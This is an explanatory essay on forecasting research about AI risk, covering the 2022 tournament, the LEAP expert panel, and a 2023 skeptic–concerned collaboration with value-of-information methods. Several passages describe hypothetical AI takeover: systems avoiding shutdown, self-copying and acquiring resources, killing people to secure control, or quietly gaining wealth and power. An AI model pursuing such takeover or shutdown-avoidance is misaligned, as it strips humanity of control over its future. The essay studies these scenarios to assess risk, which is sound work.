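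However, this is evidence about how fast AI improves, and the ultimate question also depends on what very capable AI would do. The tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, exists. For 2030, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. For 2100, they gave about 75% and 87%, though only five domain experts answered. So the typical superforecaster who answered already expected AGI this century, while superforecasters as a whole put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. Learning that AGI will come sooner than they thought gives them a reason to worry somewhat more, since there will be less time to prepare, but it barely affects their main reason for optimism, whatever that is.

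In 2026, the expert panel put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If someone accepts both forecasts, ignores the cases in between, and raises their probability of rapid progress from 10% to 50% after surprising results, their overall risk estimate rises from 2.8% to 6%. A similar doubling would bring the superforecasters' extinction estimate to about 0.8%, still well below the AI experts' 3%.

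Economists disagree about AI in a similar way. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differ mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly it will arrive. Better benchmark scores would therefore leave much of the disagreement about growth unresolved, as they would for extinction.

The concerned side's record is uneven too. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The technical predictions held up well. Kokotajlo foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and he predicted roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. Most of his political, geopolitical and cultural predictions failed. Whether capable AI leads to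 catastrophe depends a good deal on how governments and companies respond to it, and skill at extrapolating capability trends may not help much in predicting those responses.

### Does the tie show that neither side is better?

A skeptic can answer that the groups were equally accurate overall, so the concerned forecasters deserve no extra trust. The institute tested whether short-run accuracy was related to long-run views by dividing participants into four groups by accuracy and comparing their estimates of risk by 2100. It found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, and concluded that short-run accuracy offers "limited evidence" about whose long-run estimates to believe.

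Limited evidence that either side forecasts better does not show that they are equally good. Thirty-eight questions measure skill poorly, and luck in the scores hides any relationship between skill and long-run risk estimates. As a made-up example, suppose skill explains 30% of the variation in people's scores, luck explains the rest, and the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3. The correlation between scores and risk estimates would then be about 0.16, too small to be statistically significant in a group of about 110 people.

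The institute notes that simple algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Anyone who always expects the world to carry on as before will score well on such questions. The concerned think this century will be an exception, and a test made up mostly of ordinary cases can't show whether they are right. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including the one about Bostrom, and they cover a period for which the two groups' forecasts differed more.

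### A standing panel

The institute's monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has run since June 2025 and is due to continue for at least three years, long enough to see whether individuals change their minds as events unfold.

To recruit experts, Murphy and colleagues drew up lists of about 4,000 highly cited computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others. Only a small fraction of those approached, 339 experts, completed at least one of the first three surveys. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, while employees of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Weighting the responses to correct for this hardly changed the main results, but weighting can't correct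 for traits that nobody recorded, such as greater interest in the subject.

Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public take part alongside the experts. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy and for well-written reasons. Superforecasters spend a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% between the second and third.

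Each wave has five or six questions. For some, forecasters give the probability of an event. For others, they estimate the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of an outcome. These ranges let the researchers separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty, and the two contribute about equally to the total spread. Profession explains very little of the disagreement, since computer scientists, economists, company employees and policy researchers gave similar forecasts as groups but differed widely within each group.

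A third kind of question asks what the panelists themselves will say at a later date. The institute at first misreported the result of one such question, saying that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), its launch announcement, pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. Someone who expected a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" would answer 25%, even if they were sure that progress would be moderate. The institute corrected the wording within weeks. The same mistake is easy to make with any question about other people's opinions, including those used in reciprocal scoring.

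### Who moved in nine months

In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025, which provided the first test of whether panelists change their minds. The question was how AI will rank by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technological importance. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

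The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both 2025 and 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' most common choice for the likeliest level changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

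Individually, 74% of participants ended within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. If those shares apply to the 264, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 a large move down, a difference that chance could easily produce. But a whole level separates credit cards from electricity, so someone could revise their view substantially and still be among the 74%.

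The gap between the groups' averages shrank by about half, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Superforecasters moved toward the experts without the paid debate that had failed to bring the groups closer in the tournament. They now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. The median superforecaster expects AI to reach an 80% success rate in 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median expert expects this in 2030. If AGI comes this century, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

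This convergence is about AI's importance and timing, and a more important technology is not necessarily a more dangerous one. In the same wave, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. The panel's experts also differ from the tournament's, since they include many economists and policy researchers and were not chosen for work on catastrophic risk. Part of the wide gap in 2022 may therefore have come from whom the organizers counted as an AI expert.

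Later waves asked about harm and benefit directly. In the ninth, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave a median of 70%, above the experts' 62%, so this panel's superforecasters are hardly complacent about AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, in June and July 2026. If progress to 2030 is rapid, the scenario that raises the experts' estimate of catastrophe fivefold, the median expert also expects Americans to live to 95 on average in 2100, compared with 85 if progress is slow.

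The ninth wave also shows that a question's wording can determine whether an event counts. The median forecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this did not count, because the models had already been released.

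### Events and arguments

Several people who write about AI have publicly changed their minds, most of them citing something AI did. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it advanced in mathematics.

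That advance surprised the expert panel as well. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. One of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI's help in November 2026.

Robert de Neufville, who writes a newsletter on forecasting, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew that claim, citing AI's solutions to open mathematical problems and the number of AI systems near the top of a public forecasting contest. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those systems, but the contest results are public. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting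 Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that the open problem is how far their skill carries over to other kinds of question. The tournament had the same difficulty with its forecasts for 2100.

Some experts have pushed their forecasts back. The original *AI 2027* scenario had AI coding on its own by 2027. The Gentle Light's *Leading AI expert delays timeline for AI's possible harm to humanity* reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors later moved this to the early 2030s, with superintelligence possible around 2034. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the forecasts slightly shorter again and reported more confidence in the group's model. The group continued to regard the danger as serious through both changes.

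Events seem to have moved experts more than argument has, but the comparison is imperfect. Public examples exaggerate how often people change their minds, because those who do are more likely to write about it. The panel, which asked everyone, found much less movement. Events also change forecasts only through an argument about what the event implies. Patel had to believe that what happened in mathematics would also happen in AI research. Someone who thinks mathematics is special, because a computer can check a proof, could accept the same news and keep the old forecast.

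Events are harder to dismiss as biased than a debating opponent's arguments. A superforecaster could attribute an expert's warning to temperament, but not an AI's gold-medal score. So far, though, the events have been about what AI can do, and almost none have shown whether people could keep control of a system much more capable than themselves.

### Has the research changed any decision?

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that forecasts don't lead to better choices. If they did, a funder might not mind that experts still disagree. The post's author had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market, for about a year, and had made a five-figure sum betting on another. The author estimates that donors connected with effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, including tens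 of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute. Spending on malaria and caged hens has produced countable results, but the author could find no case of forecasting leading to "demonstrably better decisions". The author's explanation is that forecasting is an enjoyable game that lets people be right when others are wrong, and that the community mistakes the enjoyment for usefulness.

Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, replied in *Comment on "Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it"*. Rosenberg wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable models and advised senior national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. The clearest public example of this influence comes from the 2022 tournament, whose participants expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years.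 The camps turned out not to disagree about progress on those benchmarks. Rosenberg says this partly inspired Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and that the funder's public write-up cites the tournament.

That is a real but modest decision, and the funder also pays for the institute's research. Nobody can say whether it would have funded better benchmarks anyway. The useful finding was about where the two camps disagreed, so nobody had to decide whose probability was right in order to use it. The confidential examples may be more important, but outsiders cannot assess them.

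One commenter argued that if superforecasters are badly wrong about extinction, advice based on their forecasts may have made companies' safety policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work with companies has mostly concerned AI's role in biological and cyber attacks, where superforecasters and experts tend to agree. That removes some of the worry, but the two groups could still both be wrong, as they were about the olympiad.

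Rosenberg conceded that he was "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and superforecasters had predicted AI's capabilities, and said he would rather be able to tell decision-makers which experts to trust. He had also been surprised by how few panelists expect the drastic changes that AI companies' leaders predict, which makes it hard to compare the accuracy of the two views fairly. The institute plans to recruit more people who do expect those changes.

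Forecasts can also be defended without claiming that they guide decisions directly. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy, who had worked on yearly surveys of AI forecasts, said the surveys were meant to show everyone how fast AI is moving relative to expectations and to find out who predicts it best. By that standard, the 2022 tournament has already been somewhat useful. It recorded in advance that skilled forecasters gave olympiad gold a chance of about one in forty, so none of them can now claim to have expected it.

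## Eight weeks of skeptics and concerned experts working together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 11 skeptics and 11 concerned experts to spend eight weeks finding out why they disagreed. People often explain the tournament's stalemate by saying that participants barely talked to each other or that nobody made the case for concern well, and this project tested both explanations more fairly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the two camps ended almost as far apart as they began. Their report came out in March 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, which also covers a second study, in December 2025.

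Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on both projects, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the tournament never required people to spend time on video calls. When two people were failing to converge, nobody stepped in to ask what underlay their disagreement. The new project was designed around both video calls and this kind of intervention.

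### Who took part and what they did

The institute drew the skeptics from the tournament. Each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the researchers or other participants by reasoning well and cooperating. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The institute found most of the concerned group through recommendations. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested people, and the institute then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. It wanted people who would probably put the risk above 10% and could explain why. Several of the concerned group also had strong records in short-range forecasting.

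The institute asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most the institute would pay for. The median concerned participant worked 31, not far above the minimum of 24.

To prepare, the skeptics read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays on AI by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material that the funder's staff recommended. Most also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the British government's research agency ARIA.

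Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two had to summarize each other's views, then looked for cruxes. The researchers moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. Most of the remaining discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on points of disagreement and intervened a few times when an exchange turned combative.

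For the ultimate question, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world's annual output stays below $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars) or the human population stays below one million. The collapse had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years. World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so even the economic criterion requires losing roughly 99% of the economy.

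### Small shifts, mostly for outside reasons

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, before | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, after | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, before | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, after | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five skeptics raised theirs, four lowered theirs, and one more raised a forecast just to correct a typing error.

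The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and the ratio between them fell from 250 to about 167. But the ratio of the concerned group's mean to the skeptics' barely changed, going from 53 to 52, because both means fell. Forecasts also varied within each camp. By the end, the most worried skeptic gave 2% and the least worried concerned participant gave 2.4%.

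Little of this movement came from the discussion. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts credited the world's response to AI that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4: growing public attention, a statement signed by leading figures in AI, and possible regulation in the United States and the European Union. One went from 60% to 30%, another from 25% to 20% and the third from 21% to 18%. Those changes account for 38 of the roughly 51 percentage points by which the group's 11 forecasts fell in total, although the person who made the largest change said the news was only part of the reason.

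One of the other three had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which is the sort of update the project was meant to produce. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of one, and the last gave no reason.

Fifteen of the 22 participants changed their forecasts for reasons other than a typing error. If the institute had only asked them afterward whether their beliefs had changed, as Isch and colleagues had to do with past adversaries, most could truthfully have said yes. Because the institute recorded forecasts beforehand and asked for the reasons behind any changes, it could see that the collaboration contributed little to them.

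### Did the two sides fail to understand each other?

The researchers considered four explanations for the lasting gap. If poor engagement were the cause, a small group that talked for weeks should have converged, but it did not. To check whether participants had understood what they heard, the researchers asked everyone in a final survey for the three best arguments on each side.

Each group's answers matched the other's views well. The concerned participants correctly listed the skeptics' arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing every human is hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The skeptics correctly reported that the concerned participants see AI improving faster than people predicted, expect competition to make developers careless, and regard alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals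 people intend, as an unsolved technical problem. One skeptic, answering as a concerned participant, accused the skeptics' own team of "smug dismissiveness".

But each side's summary of the other's view left something out. Alex Lawsen, a participant, pointed out one omission in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group's first argument for its own view was that survival requires many things to go right, and the skeptics' summary of that view omits it. The concerned group's summary of the skeptics' case, as the researchers condensed it, omits the claim that 2100 is too soon, though a few individuals mentioned how long the economy takes to absorb new technology. Both omissions matter because these two points are close to the center of the disagreement.

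The researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched. They did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them, but some said it had not. Of the 11 skeptics, seven were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned experts, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that poor engagement was not the main cause of the disagreement. That seems fair for the skeptics, who did 80 hours of work and questioned experts directly. The evidence is weaker for the concerned experts, who spent less than half as much time.

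### Different expectations for 2030

The researchers tested whether the camps disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, their forecasts for 2100 should move closer together once they assume the same near-term events. They collected conditional forecasts on 33 questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. They asked each person how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. From these answers they calculated the probability of catastrophe each person would give if the event did not happen.

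The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deploying them, while the median skeptic gave 10%. But the median forecast of catastrophe was the same with or without such a rule, at 21% among the concerned and 0.1% among the skeptics.

No single question accounted for more than about 5% to 10% of the disagreement. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close about 5% of the gap.

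This result is partly due to arithmetic. People whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Very confident skeptics must therefore expect most news to change their forecasts only slightly.

The camps may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. If the question supposed that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic might imagine a harmless incident that technically meets the definition. Both could then keep their original forecasts even if they agreed about both incidents.

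Near-term events could matter more than these results imply, for two reasons. The researchers did not ask how people would respond to several surprises together, and participants were not very good at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers and the public had started paying attention.

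### Different expectations for the next thousand years

Both camps expected very capable AI this century. The researchers defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Skeptics gave a median probability of 90% that it would arrive by 2100, and the concerned gave 88%. The tournament had found similar agreement about the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

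The researchers asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

Skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but also another 350 years of human dominance. The researchers read their explanations and held follow-up calls with three of them to find out how they reconciled the two. Some skeptics compared AI to self-driving cars, which can do most of a driver's work but still struggle with many rare situations. Others thought robots would lag far behind software, leaving AI with little control over physical resources. Many also doubted that people would let powerful AI spread. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by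 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned experts.

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
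| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years for the concerned experts and 30% for the skeptics. (Medians for separate periods need not add up to 100%.) 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* highlights the 30% figure as evidence that even skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe.

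That is a surprisingly high number from people who put existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1%, but this question covered a wider list of outcomes and had a later deadline, 3023. Widening the list while keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio between the two camps' forecasts from about 167 to less than 5, though it increases the gap from about 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the deadline to 3023 as well reduces the ratio to 1.3 and the gap to 10 points.

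So the near agreement is partly about AI making life much worse, which is a different claim from extinction. The two groups can reach similar totals while worrying about different outcomes. The skeptics put the chance of human misuse of AI causing a large fall in well-being by 2100 at 4%, and the concerned group put it at 2%. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by then, and the skeptics gave 0.02%.

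Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting the year 3023, either, and many participants stressed how little confidence they had in their long-run numbers.

The answers are more useful for showing how each camp thinks about timing. The concerned experts expect the danger to come when AI becomes much more capable than people, probably within decades. They think humanity will mostly be safe if it gets through that period, and they put the risk over the nine centuries after 2100 at only a few percent. The skeptics expect AI to gain power slowly, so they expect the danger to grow slowly too. One skeptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

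Besides timing, the camps disagreed about what goals a very capable AI would have. Skeptics argued that possible goals are endless and that few of them require killing everyone. One pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens but have never tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. The concerned experts replied that an AI could kill people without having their deaths as its goal. It might remove them as a threat to its control of resources, or use up what they need to live while pursuing something else, much as humans have reshaped the land that other mammals lived on.

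Some skeptics expected AI to absorb human values from human-made training data. A concerned participant answered that a system can copy people's behavior without copying the thinking behind it, just as a person can predict an animal's behavior without thinking like the animal. Such a system might act very differently in situations unlike its training. The skeptics thought such arguments could be right but didn't find them compelling, because nobody had yet observed the predicted behavior.

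People could also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. The researchers asked how likely it was that world economic growth would exceed 15%, several times the normal rate, in any year before 2070. The median forecast was 43% among the concerned and 2% among the skeptics, and the two groups' forecasts did not overlap. But when asked what such growth would mean for existential risk, ten participants said more risk, eight said less and four said no change, and the concerned were themselves split six to five. Some thought such growth would require dangerously powerful AI, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control AI well enough to use it.

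### Different ways of reasoning about the future

The remaining explanation is that the camps reason differently about the future in general. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was that AI will wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned experts thought it was that this species will go on living alongside something smarter. Skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and concerned experts from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Drawing on its interview with Karger, 80,000 Hours adds that skeptics tend to see the world as more resilient and that the camps disagree about humanity's ability to coordinate on regulating AI.

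A concerned participant with the alias Teshi clearly explained the difference. Skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned participants do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose each list has four items and a forecaster gives every item a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The skeptics' method then puts extinction at about 6%, and the concerned method at about 94%. A forecaster who is completely unsure about every step therefore gets a confident answer either way, and the choice of list determines which one. Lawsen found this argument missing from the skeptics' summary.

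Each camp also trusted its own kind of expert. The skeptics said they would revise their forecasts if superforecasters did, and the concerned participants said the same about alignment researchers. The median skeptic would not change their forecast at all if several leading alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence and were not just following their peers. This is reasonable for each individual, but it leads both camps to discount the people most likely to tell them something new.

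This explanation fits the tournament, where people who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about nuclear war and pandemics. But the direct evidence for it is mostly the researchers' own reading of comments and calls. David Mathers, a superforecaster who worked on the tournament, questioned one part of it in the comments on the institute's summary. The researchers had written that the concerned were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. Mathers replied that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned reason that way about other subjects too. If they do it only for AI, he wrote, it may be special pleading for an idea they are attached to.

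Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts in the skeptical camp, offered a more innocent explanation. Superhuman AI has never existed, so skeptics can point to history, while anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. If Sanders is right, the same people should argue from precedent when it supports their view. Researchers could check this by having them debate a different topic, which the institute has said it would like to do.

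Personality is another possible explanation. The skeptics spent more time on each question, met deadlines more often and communicated more by email, so the researchers suspected they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. Both ideas are only hunches so far.

### What the design could not separate

All 11 concerned participants were domain experts, and nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, so an apparent difference between worried and unworried people could be a difference between specialists and generalists. Recruitment may explain this split, since the skeptics came from a tournament with many superforecasters and the concerned participants came through people who fund or do work on AI risk. But there are also worried superforecasters and unworried AI researchers. A project with enough of all four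 kinds of participant could show whether people's views or their training better explain how they reason.

The way the institute chose skeptics also limits what we can conclude from their failure to change their minds. Mathers argued that one should doubt a long argument if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. Lawsen objected that the institute had picked these superforecasters specifically because they disagreed. Their records also came from geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and several people in the concerned group had records at least as good. Sanders accepted that the selection mattered but thought the result was still informative, because the skeptics could have found holes in their early thinking and raised their risk estimates by a few points. Mathers added that the tournament's superforecasters, who weren't selected for skepticism, had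 not become more worried either.

Sanders and Mathers are right that the result has some value as evidence. It weakens the idea that skeptics would change their minds if someone explained the case for AI risk properly. It is weaker evidence about superforecasters in general, and almost no evidence about whether the case is correct.

Open Philanthropy was unusually involved for a funder. Its staff recommended concerned participants and chose reading for the skeptics, and one of its experts answered the skeptics' questions. This was a reasonable response to the complaint that the tournament lacked good advocates for concern, and the outcome did little to support the funder's view. But it also meant that the concerned participants came largely from one intellectual community, and that the project tried harder to persuade the skeptics than the concerned participants. A balanced version would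 have given the concerned participants their own reading list, perhaps on failed predictions of technological upheaval, and sessions with experts who doubt the risk.

The project also had no control group. Suppose another 22 people with similar views had given forecasts in April and again at the end of May without talking to each other. They would have seen the same news, and the concerned people among them might have lowered their forecasts just as much. Some convergence would be likely even without news, because people picked for extreme answers tend to give somewhat less extreme ones when asked again. The tournament had the same problem. Karger told 80,000 Hours that its AI experts had halved their median forecast of extinction, from 6% to 3%, and that either persuasion or the news could have been responsible.

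Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticized the study's definition of existential catastrophe. He estimated that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. In one example, AI systems seize control and kill hundreds of millions of people or more, but leave a fair number alive while the economy grows rapidly. Humanity would have permanently lost control of its future, but neither output nor population would fall below the study's thresholds. In another, AI systems gradually acquire most of the world's wealth and power by legal means and never kill anyone. He conceded that people might disagree about how bad that would be.

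Josh Rosenberg, the report's lead author, replied that the researchers had wanted a broader definition but could not write satisfactory rules for judging whether humanity had lost its long-term potential. Concerned advisers had told them that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. As a check, the researchers had also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median forecast was 32% among the concerned experts and 1% among the skeptics.

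This check addresses only part of the objection. The camps still disagree when some people survive, although the ratio between them drops to 32. The check does not cover a takeover that kills few people or none, which is what some of the concerned fear most. Rosenberg accepted that the study needed a better question about takeover. He also agreed with Greenblatt that the question about AI displacing humans was flawed, because it would count a future in which people willingly follow the advice of trustworthy AI as displacement. The 405-year gap between the camps' median dates therefore combines disagreements about AI's abilities, people's choices and the meaning of "displaced".

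### Agreeing on policy instead

After the tournament, Karger wondered whether agreement on probabilities was the wrong goal. Both camps might support the same policies, such as making AI developers legally liable for harm, even if their risk estimates differed by a factor of ten or more. Some skeptics' comments in the 2023 project support this idea. One called a 1% risk high. Another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. Mathers argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would justify spending far more on AI safety than the world does now. However, the project's forecasting questions about policy covered what governments would do, not what participants thought they should do.

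## Finding the questions that would change minds

Besides debating each other, the skeptics and concerned experts in the 2023 collaboration looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, that would resolve by 2030. Most of the questions they considered were nearly worthless as cruxes, including several that come up often in public debates about AI. The researchers showed this by measuring how much each participant would learn from the answer to each question.

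### From 250 ideas to four long forecasts

Participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, many of them in video calls and forum threads on topics such as robotics and policy. Every two weeks the researchers picked about 11 promising ones, quickly turned them into forecasting questions, and asked everyone to spend about ten minutes on each. This produced 33 quick questions.

Four questions had stricter rules, and each participant spent about an hour on them and gave written reasons. The questions were whether an evaluator would find dangerous autonomous capabilities in AI systems, whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size, whether the US government would adopt at least five of 12 proposed AI policies, and whether world economic growth would exceed 15% in any year. The growth question runs to 2070 and the others to 2030.

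Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the answer would change a person's forecast on average, allowing for how likely each answer was. Many people use "crux" more loosely, for any event that would greatly alarm them. The researchers call such events red flags instead. Red flags are useful for designing an alarm, but waiting for one is a slow way to settle a disagreement, because it may be very unlikely to happen. For example, the question about two disasters resolves "yes" only if AI kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion in damage, and then causes a disaster at least ten times as large within three years. That would raise the median skeptic's forecast of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the median skeptic put the chance of it happening at only 0.25%. Someone with those beliefs should be almost certain that the question will resolve "no", which would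 lower their forecast only to about 0.097%.

The same question shows how unstable these forecasts can be. The concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe started at 25%. If the two disasters happened, the median was 37% in the ten-minute version but 17% in the one-hour version, so the disasters went from raising the forecast to lowering it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Some participants may have thought the disasters would prove AI dangerous, and others that they would frighten governments into acting in time.

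### Measuring what an answer is worth

Value of information (VOI) measures how much someone can expect to learn about the ultimate question from the answer to a crux. Suppose a person gives existential catastrophe a probability *p* and the crux a probability *c*. They would move to *q*₁ if the crux happens and to *q*₀ if it does not. For these beliefs to be consistent, the two possible forecasts must average out to the present one:

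*c* × *q*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *q*₀ = *p*

A small chance of becoming much more worried can balance a large chance of becoming slightly less worried, but it is inconsistent to expect to become more worried on average. One skeptic guessed there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward, and noticed the inconsistency during a call. They wrote that "maybe that means my forecast is too low", and were inclined to multiply the forecast by ten.

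The next step is to measure how far a forecast moves. Because percentage points understate changes in very small forecasts, the researchers used the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. If *q* is the better-informed belief, someone who moves from *p* to *q* can expect their score to improve by

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

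Statisticians know this quantity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. VOI is its average over the two possible answers:

VOI = *c* × *D*(*q*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*q*₀, *p*)

The best possible crux would be an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Its VOI equals the person's present uncertainty, or entropy, which is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). Someone at 0.1% is already almost sure of the answer, so even an oracle would tell them little on average. To compare people fairly, the researchers divided each VOI by the oracle's VOI for that person. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a companion study from the same institute, describes the result as the fraction of a person's uncertainty that the answer to a crux question is expected to remove.

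Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with one concerned participant and one skeptic, each considering a crux with a 20% chance of happening. The table works through both cases, with information in bits. (The choice of unit does not affect the final share.)

| | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Present forecast | 25% | 1% |
| Forecast if the crux happens (20% chance) | 6.2% | 3.37% |
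| Forecast if it does not (80% chance) | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Average of the two | 25.0% | 1.0% |
| VOI | 0.042 | 0.0077 |
| Value of an oracle | 0.811 | 0.081 |
| Share of the oracle's value | 5.2% | 9.5% |

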